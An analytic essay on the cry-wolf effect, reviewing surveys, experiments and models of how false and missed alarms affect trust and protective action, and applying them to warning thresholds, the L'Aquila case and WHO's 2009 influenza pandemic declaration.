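In laboratory experiments described in a 1984 book, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz directly tested how false alarms affect trust. He threatened volunteers with painful electric shocks, then cancelled the shocks. According to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, every false alarm made the warnings seem less trustworthy. The volunteers could hardly fail to notice that the shock had not come, so the experiments show what false alarms can do once people notice them, but not how often people notice them outside a laboratory.

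Ripberger and colleagues also found in a survey that people who thought their warning system was inaccurate, whether because of false alarms or missed tornadoes, trusted the National Weather Service less. Those with less trust were less likely to say they would protect themselves in response to a hypothetical warning.

It is hard to tell from a survey whether distrust of forecasters or the impression of frequent false alarms came first. Someone who distrusts forecasters for other reasons may remember their mistakes more readily, and Trainor and colleagues suspect that each influences the other. In their interviews, people who trusted local weather providers reported fewer false alarms, even though the actual false alarm ratio made no difference to how many people reported.

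False alarms also do not seem to make people very angry. Lim and colleagues asked people how they felt during a tornado warning and once it turned out to be false. Relief rose by 1.6 points on a five-point scale and gratitude by 1.4, while fear and anxiety each fell by more than a point. Anger did not measurably change. About 58 percent said that after a false alarm they were more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, and 38 percent said they were more likely to second-guess them.

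These are people's predictions about their own behavior, and they may be flattering. But 55 percent also said they would look for more information before deciding whether to act on the next warning. This suggests that a cry-wolf effect could show up as a delay, even among people who don't ignore the warning. Someone who spends ten minutes checking a tornado warning may reach shelter too late.

### Acting on the next warning

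People often fail to act on warnings, but earlier false alarms are not necessarily the reason. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, mentions that 40 percent of residents under mandatory evacuation orders stayed put as Hurricane Ike approached the Gulf Coast in 2008, after officials had warned of "certain death". He also gives explanations that don't involve false alarms. People tend to prefer a gamble (staying) to a certain loss (evacuating). Those who have lived through many harmless storms may also underestimate a rare disaster, even if every forecast was accurate.

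To establish a cry-wolf effect, researchers have to show that earlier false alarms cause people to respond less to later warnings. Dow and Cutter (1998) looked for this effect among people who had received repeated orders to evacuate for hurricanes. Trainor and colleagues list that study among several that found no significant effect of false alarms on later decisions to evacuate.

Eleven years later, Simmons and Sutter reached the opposite conclusion in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), using records of deaths and injuries. They compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004 to see whether, other things being equal, more people were killed or injured in areas with higher false alarm ratios. An increase of one standard deviation in the local ratio (a typical difference between areas) raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent and expected injuries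 by 14 to 32 percent, depending on how they defined the area and the period over which they counted false alarms. Both rose under every definition, which makes it less likely that the result depends on one convenient choice.

If the effect is causal, it is large. A tornado otherwise expected to kill 10 people would be expected to kill 11 to 13 if the false alarm ratio were one standard deviation higher. Simmons and Sutter inferred from the casualties that people in areas with many false alarms had taken less shelter, but they did not observe what anyone did after a warning.

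Trainor and colleagues asked interviewees about their behaviour and found that each ten-point rise in a county's false alarm ratio went with 18 percent lower odds of taking any protective action. If half of the people in one county acted, about 45 percent would act in a similar county with a ratio ten points higher. The odds of sheltering, as opposed to doing nothing, were 39 percent lower for the same rise. The researchers believed this was the first quantitative evidence of a direct link between false alarm ratios and protective behaviour, but they urged significant caution in interpreting it.

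There are good reasons for that caution. Only 11 percent of the households in the sample gave an interview, and nearly a third of those interviewed were over 65, compared with 13 percent of the population in those counties. A more serious problem is that the 804 people lived in only 17 places, so there were at most 17 ratios to compare. The analysis adjusted for the number of tornadoes in each county but not for the strength of the storm people had just experienced, although people have more reason to shelter when they can see a violent tornado than when the sky is clear. Each county's ratio also included the year of the storm, so a false alarm could both raise the ratio and give people less reason to shelter, which would produce the observed pattern without any loss of trust.

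Lim and colleagues repeated the test with many more counties and found no effect of the actual ratio or of the number of warnings a county had received. In their first two surveys, a ten-point rise in the county ratio went with about 6 percent higher odds of acting, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3 percent lower to 15 percent higher. The earlier result, an 18 percent drop in the telephone interviews, is far outside that interval, so their data are evidence against an effect that large.

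Oddly, they also found that people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to say they had acted on a warning. The odds rose by about 8 percent for each ten-point increase in how common people thought false alarms were. Taking shelter may make a false alarm more memorable. A family that spends half an hour in a cupboard will remember that no tornado came, while one that ignored the warning may never have checked. If so, acting on warnings led people to think false alarms were common.

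### Experiments with controlled false alarms

In an experiment, researchers can choose who receives false alarms, which rules out the possibility that those people already differed from the others. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, asked participants to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting had a cost, but not salting brought a large penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. Each participant saw a forecast of the overnight low and a recommendation from a decision aid. The researchers varied how often the aid recommended salt on nights that stayed above freezing. Lim and colleagues describe the effect of additional false alarms in this experiment as only moderate.

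Participants made worse decisions when the rate of false alarms was very high, as the cry-wolf effect predicts, but also when it was very low. Lowering the rate slightly did not significantly affect the quality of their decisions or how often they followed the advice. This is discouraging for warning services that hope to get people to heed warnings again by issuing slightly fewer false alarms. Adding a probability to the forecast improved both compliance and decisions.

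Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, ran an experiment with 2,000 people in the United Kingdom. It lasted ten rounds, each of which stood for a season:

1. The participant received 500 points, worth £5, and would lose them all if the season was extreme and they had no protection.
2. A forecast gave the probability of an extreme season, with a warning if this was 60 percent or more.
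3. The participant stated the most they would pay for protection.
4. The participant learned whether the season had been extreme.

At the end, the computer picked one season and paid the participant according to its outcome, so people had a reason to answer honestly. One group received accurate forecasts, another received forecasts that warned far too often, and a third received forecasts that warned far too rarely. In the tenth season everyone received an accurate forecast, so any difference between the groups came from their earlier experience.

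| Forecasts in the first nine seasons | Seasons with a false alarm | Seasons with a missed alarm | Average offer after a warning | Average offer without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accurate** | 13% | 13% | 330 points | 170 points |
| **Too many warnings** | 48% | 14% | 305 points | 170 points |
| **Too few warnings** | 13% | 47% | 349 points | 202 points |

People who had received too many warnings offered 25 points less for protection after a warning than people who had received accurate forecasts. This cry-wolf effect was a drop of only 8 percent, or 0.2 standard deviations. In the group with too many warnings, an extreme season followed about 42 percent of the warnings, compared with about 75 percent in the accurate group. Someone who took those figures at face value and cared only about average winnings would have lowered their offer by about 160 points rather than 25.

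The experiment also provides the best evidence on how long the effect of a false alarm lasts. False alarms in the first three seasons reduced offers in the tenth about as much as false alarms in the last three, and Hembach-Stunden and colleagues conclude that people do not regain lost trust in warnings. But the ten seasons took only about ten minutes, so the experiment cannot show whether the effect lasts five years.

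The design also limits what a warning body can learn from the experiment. The group with too many warnings saw forecasts that overstated the risk, showing 60 percent for a season with a true risk of 15 percent, so these people had good reason to discount them. An honest body can also raise many false alarms, because it considers a missed emergency so harmful that it warns at a low probability. People would quite possibly forgive those false alarms more easily, especially if the body had stated the probability, but this experiment did not test that.

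The stated probability mattered much more than the history of errors. Even people who had received many false alarms offered more when the forecast gave a higher probability. This effect was up to about 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.2 for the cry-wolf effect. But everyone in the experiment saw probabilities, so it cannot show how people would have behaved without them. The direct evidence that adding a probability helps comes from the road-salting experiment.

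### Why the results conflict

The studies measured different things, as the table shows.

| Study | Measure of false alarms | Measure of response | Result where false alarms were more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Official local ratio | Deaths and injuries | More casualties |
| Trainor and colleagues | Official county ratio | Reported action in a recent storm | Less action |
| Trainor and colleagues | Perceived frequency | Reported action in a recent storm | No effect |
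| Lim and colleagues | Official county ratio | Reported action in a past storm | No effect |
| Lim and colleagues | Perceived ratio | Reported action in a past storm | More action |
| Ripberger and colleagues | Perceived accuracy | Stated response to a hypothetical warning | Less trust and so less action |
| LeClerc and Joslyn | Rate set by the researchers | Decisions about salting roads | Worse decisions at very high rates |
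| Hembach-Stunden and colleagues | History set by the researchers | Points offered for protection | Offers 8 percent lower |

Actual and perceived false alarms are almost unrelated in the surveys, so a study of one cannot confirm or refute a study of the other. This makes Simmons and Sutter's result harder to explain, because it is unclear how a high local ratio could make residents less likely to take shelter if they cannot tell that it is high. Residents may have learned from experience without being able to put it into numbers, as Ripberger's results suggest. Local broadcasters and emergency managers, who know the record better, may also pass on warnings with less urgency. If neither explanation holds, the high ratios and the deaths may have a common cause.

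A common cause is plausible because false alarm ratios and many other dangers both vary with geography. Lim and colleagues note that most US tornado deaths occur in the Southeast, partly because many people there live in mobile homes. The region also has frequent weak and short-lived tornadoes, and the false alarm ratios in their surveys were well above the national average. Researchers can adjust for measured differences, such as the strength of each tornado. But Hembach-Stunden and colleagues argue that location is likely to correlate with many influences on behaviour, including income and attitudes to risk, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of false alarms without an experiment.

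Experiments solve that problem but raise doubts about realism. People may act differently when deciding how many points to spend than when deciding whether to carry three children to a neighbour's basement at night. Surveys about hypothetical warnings have the same weakness. Reports of past behaviour are closer to real life, but memory can distort them, especially if the storm was years ago. Casualty records don't depend on memory or on what people say they would do, but they reflect the quality of buildings and hospitals as well as whether people took shelter.

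Whether a warning counts as false also depends on the area considered. If a tornado strikes the far end of the warned area, the National Weather Service records a hit, but a family 20 kilometres away may call it a false alarm. Lim and colleagues cite interviews in which southern residents counted any watch, warning or siren as false unless a tornado was clearly present. Missed alarms are just as ambiguous. The study *Tornadoes Without Warning* describes a significant tornado in the Morristown forecast office's area for which forecasters issued no tornado warning but did issue thunderstorm warnings, one of them tagged "tornado possible". This would officially count as a miss, though some residents may have thought the warning was good enough.

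The experiments are the best evidence on whether the cry-wolf effect exists, and they indicate that it does. They are less useful for judging how large it is in real emergencies. Field studies are better suited to that, but their results conflict even on the direction of the effect. A very large effect seems unlikely for tornado warnings, because people have lived with a false alarm ratio of about 75 percent for years and many still take shelter. Even a small effect could lead to deaths, though, when millions of people receive the warnings.

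### What missed alarms do

Missed alarms reduce trust too, so there is little evidence that a body protects its credibility by staying silent unless it is sure. Ripberger and colleagues found that people trusted forecasters less if they thought the forecasters had missed tornadoes. In the experiment by Hembach-Stunden and colleagues, the groups with too many or too few warnings both trusted the forecasts less than the group with accurate forecasts.

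People who trusted the warnings less sometimes protected themselves more. Those who had lived through many missed alarms offered 202 points when there was no warning, compared with 170 in the accurate group, because they had learned that they could be in danger without one. They also offered slightly more than the accurate group when there was a warning, although the researchers had expected the opposite. The researchers' explanation is that these people came to believe that the forecasts were generally too low, so a forecast of 60 percent probably meant a higher risk.

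This extra caution can be wasteful. After a warning, people with a history of missed alarms paid less attention to the stated probability than other groups, and tended to offer a lot whether it was 60 or 85 percent. People may therefore overreact to weak warnings from a body that has missed emergencies. LeClerc and Joslyn's participants did worse when false alarms were very rare. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues point out that fewer false alarms in that experiment also meant more missed frosts, and that people then followed the advice less. The two experiments therefore disagree about whether misses make people more or less responsive to the next warning, though misses were harmful in both.

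The group with too few warnings also shows why a false alarm ratio can mislead when warnings are rare. These people each received only one or two warnings in the first nine seasons, and roughly 80 percent of those were false, the highest ratio of the three groups. Yet they responded most strongly to the final warning. They had seen few false alarms in total and many disasters without any warning, which seems to have mattered more than the ratio.

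Simmons and Sutter estimate that false alarms and advance notice affect deaths and injuries about equally. They conclude that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by doing the reverse. Only better forecasts, which would detect more tornadoes with fewer false alarms, would clearly help. Lim and colleagues, who found no harm from false alarms, advise forecasters to issue a tornado warning when they are undecided. Which advice is right depends largely on whether the casualty figures reflect a real cry-wolf effect.

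### From households to governments

All of these studies are about individuals, and most are about frequent warnings. The average county in the southeastern surveys had a tornado warning about every five months. WHO declares emergencies much less often, and when it does, it calls mainly on governments to act.

False alarms of a dam failure in Carnation, Washington, come closer to a rare declaration of a catastrophe. Nautilus reports that in July 2020 a work crew accidentally set off the siren, and a recorded voice told about 2,000 residents that the dam above them had failed. People fled, and traffic came to a standstill. Seven more false alarms followed over the next four years. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and found that nobody else was coming. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. But the head of the local senior centre said the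 false alarms had left her organisation better prepared.

Reactions to the false missile alert in Hawaii in 2018 were divided. In a survey afterwards, one person said he could never trust the state's emergency agency again, while others said they would be readier to take precautions next time. An operator's mistake had caused the alert. A mistaken declaration based on reasonable evidence might damage trust less, since many people distinguish between a justified warning and a careless one.

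Governments differ from households at almost every step of the cry-wolf effect. They are much more likely to notice a false alarm. A family may never learn whether a tornado touched down somewhere in the county, but a health ministry knows that it bought vaccines nobody used. Parliaments and auditors also make sure that the ministry remembers, as the Council of Europe's complaint about the 2009 influenza declaration shows. Governments therefore probably complete the steps that households are most likely to miss.

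Governments are also likely to feel differently from households after a false alarm. Residents who shelter for half an hour lose little, so they can easily feel grateful. A minister who has spent millions on an epidemic that turned out to be mild has to defend the spending to people who never feared it. The relief that Lim and colleagues found among households is therefore weak evidence that governments will be as forgiving of false alarms.

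Governments depend less on trust than households do. A household can't check the evidence behind a warning, but most governments have scientists who can. A government with capable scientists may act on a well-supported declaration even if the body that issued it has been wrong before. A government without them has to rely more on the body's reputation or copy what its neighbours do.

However, checking can take governments weeks. If harm doubles every three weeks, a government that spends three weeks confirming a declaration it would once have accepted immediately will face an emergency twice as large. Lost credibility may therefore mainly slow governments' responses, an effect that would not show up in a count of which governments eventually acted.

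Whether people believe a declaration matters least when it has automatic legal effects. If an insurance contract pays out when a certifier declares an emergency, the insurer has to pay whether or not it trusts the certifier. An insurer that distrusted the certifier would demand a higher premium or a different certifier when the contract came up for renewal.

Each error also matters more when declarations are rare. The National Weather Service issues so many tornado warnings that one more false alarm hardly changes its false alarm ratio. If a body has made four declarations and one was false, a second false alarm would raise its ratio from 25 to 40 percent. Critics will probably talk about the particular case rather than the ratio. Neither experiments with repeated false alarms nor surveys about tornadoes can measure how much a single famous false alarm matters.

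The benefit of stating probabilities may well carry over to emergency declarations, because officials can use a number at least as well as the public can. If a body declares an emergency and puts the chance of a severe epidemic at 30 percent, governments can see that a mild outcome was always more likely. They can also compare the figure with their own estimate and with the cost of acting. But people in the road-salting experiment saw many forecasts and soon learned how each one turned out. A government that hears "30 percent" once in several years has far less evidence for deciding whether to trust such numbers.

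## How a warning body's record should change its threshold

The cost-loss rule, which sets the threshold at C / L, treats every decision separately. But a false alarm may also make people less likely to respond to the next emergency, and the rule doesn't count that harm. WHO's difficulty in alerting its member states to pandemics prompted *Warning Against Recurring Risks* (Alizamir, de Véricourt and Wang, 2020), a mathematical study that describes a trade-off between getting a proper response today and keeping a reputation that will bring a response later. Three other models show how this trade-off changes the threshold.

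### Users who tolerate few false alarms

Roulston and Smith kept the cost-loss rule but assumed that only some users act on a warning. The share who act is the compliance rate, and it rises with the forecaster's threshold because a higher threshold means fewer false alarms. In words, their equation is:

average loss = losses in events without a warning + compliance × cost of acting on warnings + (1 − compliance) × losses in events with a warning

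In the simplest version, the share of users who act on a warning equals the threshold, so a forecaster who warns at 5 percent persuades 5 percent of them. If forecast probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent and acting costs almost nothing, the average loss is smallest at a threshold of 58 percent, whereas the ordinary rule would put it close to zero.

This assumption is very harsh. With evenly spread probabilities, a 5 percent threshold makes about half of all warnings false, and in the model 95 percent of users then ignore them. More than half of tornado warnings are false, and many people still heed them. Roulston and Smith also tried milder versions. In one, with a cost-loss ratio of 1 percent, the best threshold is about 30 percent. Warning at that threshold instead of at 1 percent raises compliance from about 40 to 79 percent and cuts the average loss by more than half.

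When users are very intolerant of false alarms and confident forecasts are rare, raising the threshold reduces the average loss by less than 5 percent, because these users act only when the forecaster is nearly certain. The UK Met Office used a threshold of 60 percent for its early warnings of severe weather. Imperfect compliance could justify a threshold that high, but by Roulston and Smith's estimate the gain would probably be small.

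### Trust that rises and falls with results

In that model compliance depends only on the threshold, so a run of bad luck makes no difference. Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2022), in *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness*, let trust change with each result. They simulated 1,000 years of floods and flood forecasts:

1. Trust is a score between 0 and 1. It rises by 0.1 after a correct warning, falls by 0.1 after a false alarm or a missed flood, and stays the same in quiet years.
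2. Memory of past floods, also a score between 0 and 1, rises with the damage each flood does and then fades, halving about every 25 years.
3. Preparedness is the average of trust and memory.
4. When a warning precedes a flood, preparedness reduces the damage, by up to 80 percent if the community is fully prepared.

With these numbers, one false alarm raises the damage in the next correctly forecast flood by about 8 percent. In one simulation, a series of false alarms between years 430 and 440 destroyed much of the community's trust. A severe flood in year 452 did more damage than the same flood did in a version of the model without trust, even though forecasters had warned of it.

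Sawada and colleagues found that forecasters should keep the threshold fairly high even if protective action costs nothing, because false alarms reduce trust and so increase the damage from later floods. The choice of threshold matters more where floods are rare, since forecasters there have few chances to regain trust and people have few memories of floods to keep them prepared. But the researchers concede that data do not fully support their equation for trust.

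### Orders that people see through

People may also discount orders without remembering any particular false alarm. Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi (2019), in *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation*, model a game between an authority and a person it can order to leave a building. A detector signals either threat or safety to the authority. The person sees only whether the authority orders an evacuation, then decides whether to obey.

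Problems arise when the employer and the worker weigh the costs differently. In the paper's example, an evacuation costs a worker $200 in lost income and costs the employer $100 per worker, plus $20 for giving the order. Both value the worker's life at $1.5 million. The employer therefore wants an evacuation once the chance of a real threat exceeds 0.8 in 10,000, while the worker wants to leave only above about 1.3 in 10,000.

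Suppose the chance of a threat is 1.2 in 10,000 and the detector is right 55 percent of the time. A threat signal raises the chance to about 1.5 in 10,000 and a safety signal lowers it to about 1.0. After a safety signal, the employer still wants everyone to leave, but the workers would rather stay. If workers obeyed every order, the employer would order evacuations on safety signals too, and workers could no longer learn anything about the signal from an order. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, the employer orders an evacuation on every threat signal and on 27 percent of safety signals. Workers obey 44 percent of the time.

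Rigos and colleagues illustrate this outcome with a more common threat (5 in 10,000) and a detector that is right 80 percent of the time. With those values, their formula gives a probability of ordering an evacuation that is above 1, which is impossible. The figures above therefore assume a rarer threat and a weaker detector.

A detector that was right 60 percent of the time would solve the problem, because a safety signal would then lower the chance of a threat to just below the employer's own threshold. The employer would order evacuations only on threat signals, and workers would always obey. Raising the cost of giving an order from $20 to about $46 per worker would have the same effect, though Rigos and colleagues consider this wasteful. The same reasoning suggests that governments will more readily believe a declaration if they know the certifier has something to lose by making it without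 good evidence.

### How far one false alarm should raise the threshold

An example shows how much credibility can matter. Suppose C = 1, L = 20, and 80 percent of people comply with a declaration. Only those who comply bear the cost and avoid the loss, so a declaration has a total cost of 0.8 and prevents a loss of 16 if the emergency is real. The threshold is still 0.8/16, or 5 percent.

Now suppose that one false alarm lowers compliance with the next true alarm from 80 to 70 percent. When that alarm comes, a tenth of the population will fail to spend 1 to avoid a loss of 20. The credibility cost of a false alarm, K, is therefore 0.1 × 19 = 1.9. The certifier pays K only if the alarm is false, which changes the rule to:

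declare if p > (0.8 + K) / (16 + K)

With K = 1.9 the threshold is 2.7 / 17.9, or 15 percent, three times what it was.

This assumes that another true alarm is sure to come while people still remember the false one. If they forget after two years, K depends on how often true alarms occur:

| Average time between true alarms | Chance of one within two years | K | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 98% | 1.87 | 15% |
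| 2 years | 63% | 1.20 | 12% |
| 20 years | 10% | 0.18 | 6% |
| 100 years | 2% | 0.04 | 5% |

For a body whose true alarms are 20 years apart, concern for credibility raises the threshold by one percentage point. Few certifiers can estimate the probability of an emergency to within a point.

This seems to contradict the flood model, in which trust matters more where floods are rare. The results differ because trust in the flood model never recovers with time. If only a success can restore credibility, a false alarm will still do its full damage when the next emergency comes decades later, and the threshold should be 15 percent however rare emergencies are. Governments change ministers and staff over 20 years, so they probably forget some false alarms, but nobody has measured how much they forget.

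The next emergency may also be much worse than the present one. If it would cause a loss of 200 instead of 20, K is about ten times as large, and the threshold is 15 percent even with 20 years between true alarms. A certifier that handles both minor and catastrophic threats therefore has more reason to be careful about declaring the minor ones.

A ten-point drop after one false alarm is probably too pessimistic, at least for the public. In the experiment with ten simulated seasons, about three extra false alarms lowered people's offers for protection by 8 percent. If compliance fell at that rate, one false alarm would lower it by about two points, and the threshold would be 7 percent even if another true alarm were certain. The example also leaves out the credibility a certifier can gain by declaring. If a correct declaration raises compliance by ten points and a missed emergency lowers it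 by ten, the 15 percent threshold falls to 12 percent.

Whether a body with a bad record should raise its threshold further depends on how people lose trust. If each false alarm lowers compliance by ten percentage points, a body that starts at 40 percent compliance should use a threshold of 23 percent, compared with 15 percent for a body that starts at 80. Its declarations achieve half as much, but each false alarm does the same damage. If each false alarm instead removes an eighth of the remaining compliance, the threshold is 15 percent at every level, so a distrusted body has no reason to be more cautious than a trusted one.

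### US tornado warnings after 2011

Forecasters at the US National Weather Service came under pressure to raise their warning threshold after the tornadoes of spring 2011, particularly the one that struck Joplin, Missouri. Reviews of the disaster led to calls for fewer false alarms. According to Bushfire CRC's *Crying Wolf*, the Service had already said in 2010 that it was trying to reduce false alarms because it expected them to make people complacent.

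Brooks and Correia found in the warning records that forecasters warned of 70 percent of tornadoes in advance in 2011, but only about 50 percent in each year from 2013 to 2016. Advance warnings gave an average of 15.6 minutes' notice from 2012 to 2016, down from 18.8 minutes over the previous 26 years. The false alarm ratio also fell.

Forecasters could still tell dangerous storms from harmless ones as well as before. Detections and false alarms both fell in the way signal detection theory predicts when skill stays the same and the threshold for warning rises. Tornadoes were about as strong and long-lasting as before, so the weather does not explain the change. Warnings of severe thunderstorms, which had not faced the same pressure, performed about as well as they had earlier. Forecasters also issued more warnings after a tornado had touched down, as one would expect if they were waiting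 for firmer evidence.

The drop was also partly due to shorter tornado warnings, whose usual length fell from 45 to 30 minutes around the same time, reducing detection and notice. Brooks and Correia inferred the higher threshold from the pattern of warnings and did not cite any instruction to forecasters. Still, the contrast with thunderstorm warnings makes their explanation fairly convincing.

They calculate that when the false alarm ratio is near 75 percent, lowering it by one percentage point also lowers the detection rate by about two points. Suppose 100 tornadoes occur and forecasters warn of 70 of them, with 210 false alarms. Lowering the ratio to 70 percent would reduce detection to about 60 tornadoes and false alarms to 140. Forecasters would issue 80 fewer warnings, ten of which would have been correct. The change is worthwhile only if the loss a correct warning prevents is less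 than eight times the cost of issuing a warning, including any damage to credibility.

Brooks and Correia knew of no research that had estimated these costs, so the Service had changed its threshold without good evidence that the new one was better. The harm may have been limited, because most of the extra misses were weak tornadoes. But *Warning Performance Analytics through the Lens of a Tornado's Lifecycle* (Sherburn, Nagele and Treadway, 2024) points out that the official targets for detection, false alarms and notice are the same for tornadoes of every strength, so those targets gave forecasters no reason to put the dangerous ones first.

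### The L'Aquila prosecutions

Italian officials were prosecuted for the opposite reason. Tremors had shaken the city of L'Aquila for months when the Major Risks Commission, an official panel of experts, met on 31 March 2009 to assess the danger. Six days later, a magnitude-6.3 earthquake killed 309 people. In October 2012 a court sentenced six scientists and one government official to six years in prison each. Live Science's *L'Aquila Earthquake Scientists Win Manslaughter Appeal* reports that prosecutors claimed reassuring statements by the official, Bernardo De Bernardinis, then a deputy director of Italy's Civil Protection Department, had convinced residents to sleep indoors on the night of the earthquake.

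According to the geoscience magazine Eos, the charges were that they had assessed the risk inadequately and falsely reassured the population, and so contributed to 29 of the deaths. The court did not convict them for failing to predict an earthquake.

On 10 November 2014 an appeals court cleared the six scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* describes residents outside the courtroom shouting "shame". The prosecution and the civil parties appealed again. On 20 November 2015 the Court of Cassation, Italy's supreme court, confirmed that the scientists were innocent, according to INGV, the national institute of geophysics and volcanology. Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015) reports that De Bernardinis's conviction stood.

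An official who is right not to declare an emergency can still be wrong to tell people that they are safe, because reassurance may stop them from taking precautions that make sense for them. After months of tremors, the chance of a large earthquake in any one week may still have been too small to justify emptying a city. But a household can take much cheaper precautions than a government. If a night in the car costs a family the equivalent of $50 and would save lives worth $5 million if the house collapsed, the family should sleep in the car whenever the chance of a collapse that night is above 1 in 100,000.

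The prosecutions gave experts a reason to avoid reassuring anyone, even when reassurance is correct. Experts could do this by warning at a lower probability or refusing to comment. The acquittals probably weakened that incentive, but by then the scientists had spent about five years in legal proceedings.

### Minimising losses or minimising blame

A certifier that wants to avoid blame will not necessarily choose the threshold that is best for the public. Let F be the blame it expects for a false alarm and M the blame it expects for a missed one. If it cares only about blame, it will:

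declare if p > F / (F + M)

With C = 1 and L = 20, the public loses 1 from a false alarm and 19 more from a missed emergency than it would have lost if the certifier had declared. The certifier will choose the right threshold of 5 percent only if people blame it 19 times as much for a missed emergency as for a false alarm. If they blame it only four times as much, its threshold will be 20 percent, and if they blame it 99 times as much, its threshold will be 1 percent.

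The two thresholds are likely to differ most for unlikely catastrophes. If L rises from 20 to 2,000, the threshold that minimises public losses falls from 5 percent to 0.05 percent. But a certifier can lose its job only once, and a disaster 100 times as large will not bring 100 times the blame, so its threshold will fall much less than it should.

*Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) provides some direct evidence that fear of blame makes people too slow to warn. Its ten studies had 5,342 participants, including local policymakers, legal experts and AI researchers. People were reluctant to warn of unlikely but large-scale risks because they expected others to call them alarmist and blame them for wasted resources if nothing happened. They were more reluctant when they would be warning alone or when the risk was speculative. Both conditions often apply to a body that has to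 declare a new kind of emergency.

Caviola and colleagues propose letting experts warn anonymously. A certifier can hardly declare an emergency anonymously, but its advisers could give their probabilities without being named. This might make the advisers more candid, but it would also make careless ones harder to hold to account.

Blame can also shift with the latest scandal. After a notorious false alarm, F is high and the certifier will wait too long, which is how some critics explain WHO's slowness over Ebola in 2014. After a notorious miss, M is high and it will declare too readily. Neither kind of scandal changes C or L, so the right threshold stays the same unless the scandal reveals something new about them or about how people respond.

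People sometimes blame a warning body both for alerting too often and for alerting too late. After flash floods killed 15 people in the Aude department of southern France in October 2018, a representative of the interior ministry said that forecasters used the orange alert so often that people ignored it, and that they had raised the more serious red alert too late (Adam, 2020, *VigiFlood*). Yet the department had received only three orange alerts for rain and floods that year before the disaster. A warning body can evidently get a reputation for false alarms without having raised very many.

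A certifier that is protecting itself can always claim to be protecting its credibility for the public's sake. The example with C = 1 and L = 20 can be used to test that claim. K would have to be 14.4 to justify waiting until an emergency is 50 percent likely. Even if another true alarm were certain to follow, one false alarm would have to cut compliance with it from 80 percent to about 4 percent. No study of false alarms has found an effect close to that size. In this example, credibility might justify waiting until an emergency is 10 or 15 percent likely, but a certifier that waits for 50 percent is probably worried about blame.

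## Whether the 2009 influenza pandemic declaration was a false alarm

WHO made two announcements about influenza in 2009, using different criteria. In April the Director-General, Margaret Chan, declared the first PHEIC, and on 11 June she announced that a pandemic had begun. Critics who accused WHO of raising a false alarm mostly meant the June announcement.

WHO later asked a committee of outside experts to review its response. Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine, chaired the committee. It interviewed officials, critics and vaccine makers, and had access to WHO's internal documents. It reported its findings in WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011).

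### How WHO could raise the alarm

The International Health Regulations, in force since June 2007, defined a PHEIC as an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. The procedure had three steps:

1. A country that noticed an unusual event asked itself four questions: whether the event was serious, whether it was unexpected, whether it might spread abroad, and whether it might lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to any two was yes, the country had to notify WHO.
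2. The Emergency Committee advised the Director-General on whether the event was a PHEIC and what countries should do about it.
3. The Director-General alone decided, and could issue temporary recommendations. Countries that imposed stricter measures had to justify them, but WHO could not penalise those that didn't.

For influenza, WHO also had a scale of six phases, which told governments when to carry out each part of their pandemic plans.

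| Phase | What has happened | Stated probability of a pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| **1–3** | An animal virus has caused, at most, scattered human cases or small clusters | Uncertain |
| **4** | The virus spreads between people well enough to sustain outbreaks in a community | Medium to high |
| **5** | Two countries in one WHO region have sustained community outbreaks | High to certain |
| **6** | A country in another WHO region has them too | Pandemic in progress |

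The phases measured only how far a virus had spread. A virus that caused nothing worse than a sore throat could reach phase 6.

### From the first cases to phase 6

| Date in 2009 | Event |
|---|---|
| February to early March | The first cases occur in Mexico, where they look like the end of the usual influenza season |
| 12 April | Mexico reports that an outbreak in the farming community of La Gloria may be a PHEIC |
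| 23 April | Laboratories in Canada and the United States find the same new virus in Mexican patients and two Californian children |
| 25 April | The Emergency Committee meets for the first time, and Chan declares a PHEIC but leaves the phase at 3 |
| 27 April | Chan raises the phase to 4 |
| 29 April | Chan raises the phase to 5 |
| 11 June | Chan raises the phase to 6, which means a pandemic |

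The detection delay was about 7 to 12 weeks, and the decision delay for the PHEIC was two days. WHO had a plan to stop a new influenza virus at its source with antiviral drugs and quarantine, but the plan allowed at most three weeks. By 27 April there were confirmed cases in Canada, Spain and the United Kingdom, and the Emergency Committee advised that containment was no longer possible. The alarm could therefore reduce the harm of a pandemic but not prevent one.

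WHO was much slower to announce phase 6. By 9 June, 73 countries had reported 26,563 confirmed cases. According to Fineberg's committee, WHO waited until sustained spread in several regions was undeniable. The Emergency Committee was unanimous in its advice on 11 June.

### The charge that WHO changed the definition

In December 2009 Wolfgang Wodarg, a German epidemiologist and member of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, introduced a motion titled "Faked pandemics". The Assembly appointed the British MP Paul Flynn to investigate. Wodarg told the inquiry that WHO had been able to declare a pandemic only because it had changed the definition and lowered the threshold.

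In *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic*, Flynn (2010) compared how WHO's website described pandemics before and after 4 May 2009. The old text described worldwide epidemics "with enormous numbers of deaths and illness", while the new text allowed for mild pandemics. A WHO spokeswoman said the old wording had been an error. Flynn also cited reports that China, Japan, the United Kingdom and a dozen other countries had urged WHO to be very cautious about declaring a pandemic, for fear of causing panic.

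Fineberg's committee found that the official definition had depended only on spread and that the old web page had misdescribed it. WHO is also unlikely to have rewritten its criteria to fit this virus, since it began revising its pandemic guidance in November 2007 and invited public comments on a draft in the autumn of 2008, months before the first cases.

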